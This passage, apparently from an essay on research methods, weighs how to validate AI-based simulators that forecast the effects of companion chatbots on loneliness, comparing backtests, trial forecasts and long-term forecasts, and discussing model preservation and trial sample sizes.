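| Check | Tests a modern model | Tests companions | Covers decades | Result available |
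|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on television | No | No | Yes | As soon as somebody runs it |
| Forecast of a new trial | Yes | Yes | No | Within months |
| Yearly forecasts for a group of users | Yes | Yes | Eventually | Every year |
| Twenty-year forecast | Yes, though obsolete by then | Yes | Yes | In the 2040s |

Yearly forecasts could begin with people already taking part in research. Zhang and colleagues say their field needs studies with three or more surveys. If they contact their 439 users again, a simulator could first use each person's earlier answers to predict the next ones. Good predictions would not prove that it can predict the effects of companions, since lonely people tend to stay lonely with or without a chatbot. But researchers would find its mistakes within a year instead of twenty.

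For the long forecasts, researchers need to preserve the simulator as well as its answers. Companies withdraw old models, so the team should use one whose weights it can store, and save the prompts, the scoring rule and the assumptions about how companions will behave. Hausfather and colleagues could use the climate models of the 1970s because the modelers had published both their projected temperatures and the changes in carbon dioxide that the projections were based on.

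The trials also need to improve. If a companion changes loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, about as much as leaving Facebook changed people's mood, a simple comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start could reduce that to perhaps 1,000, since loneliness changes little in a month. The trials described here assigned companions to people individually, so they miss most of the effects on users' friends. A trial that gave companions to some whole student residences and not to others could measure the effects on both users and their friends. It would also show whether a simulator can predict what happens when a person's friends have companions too.
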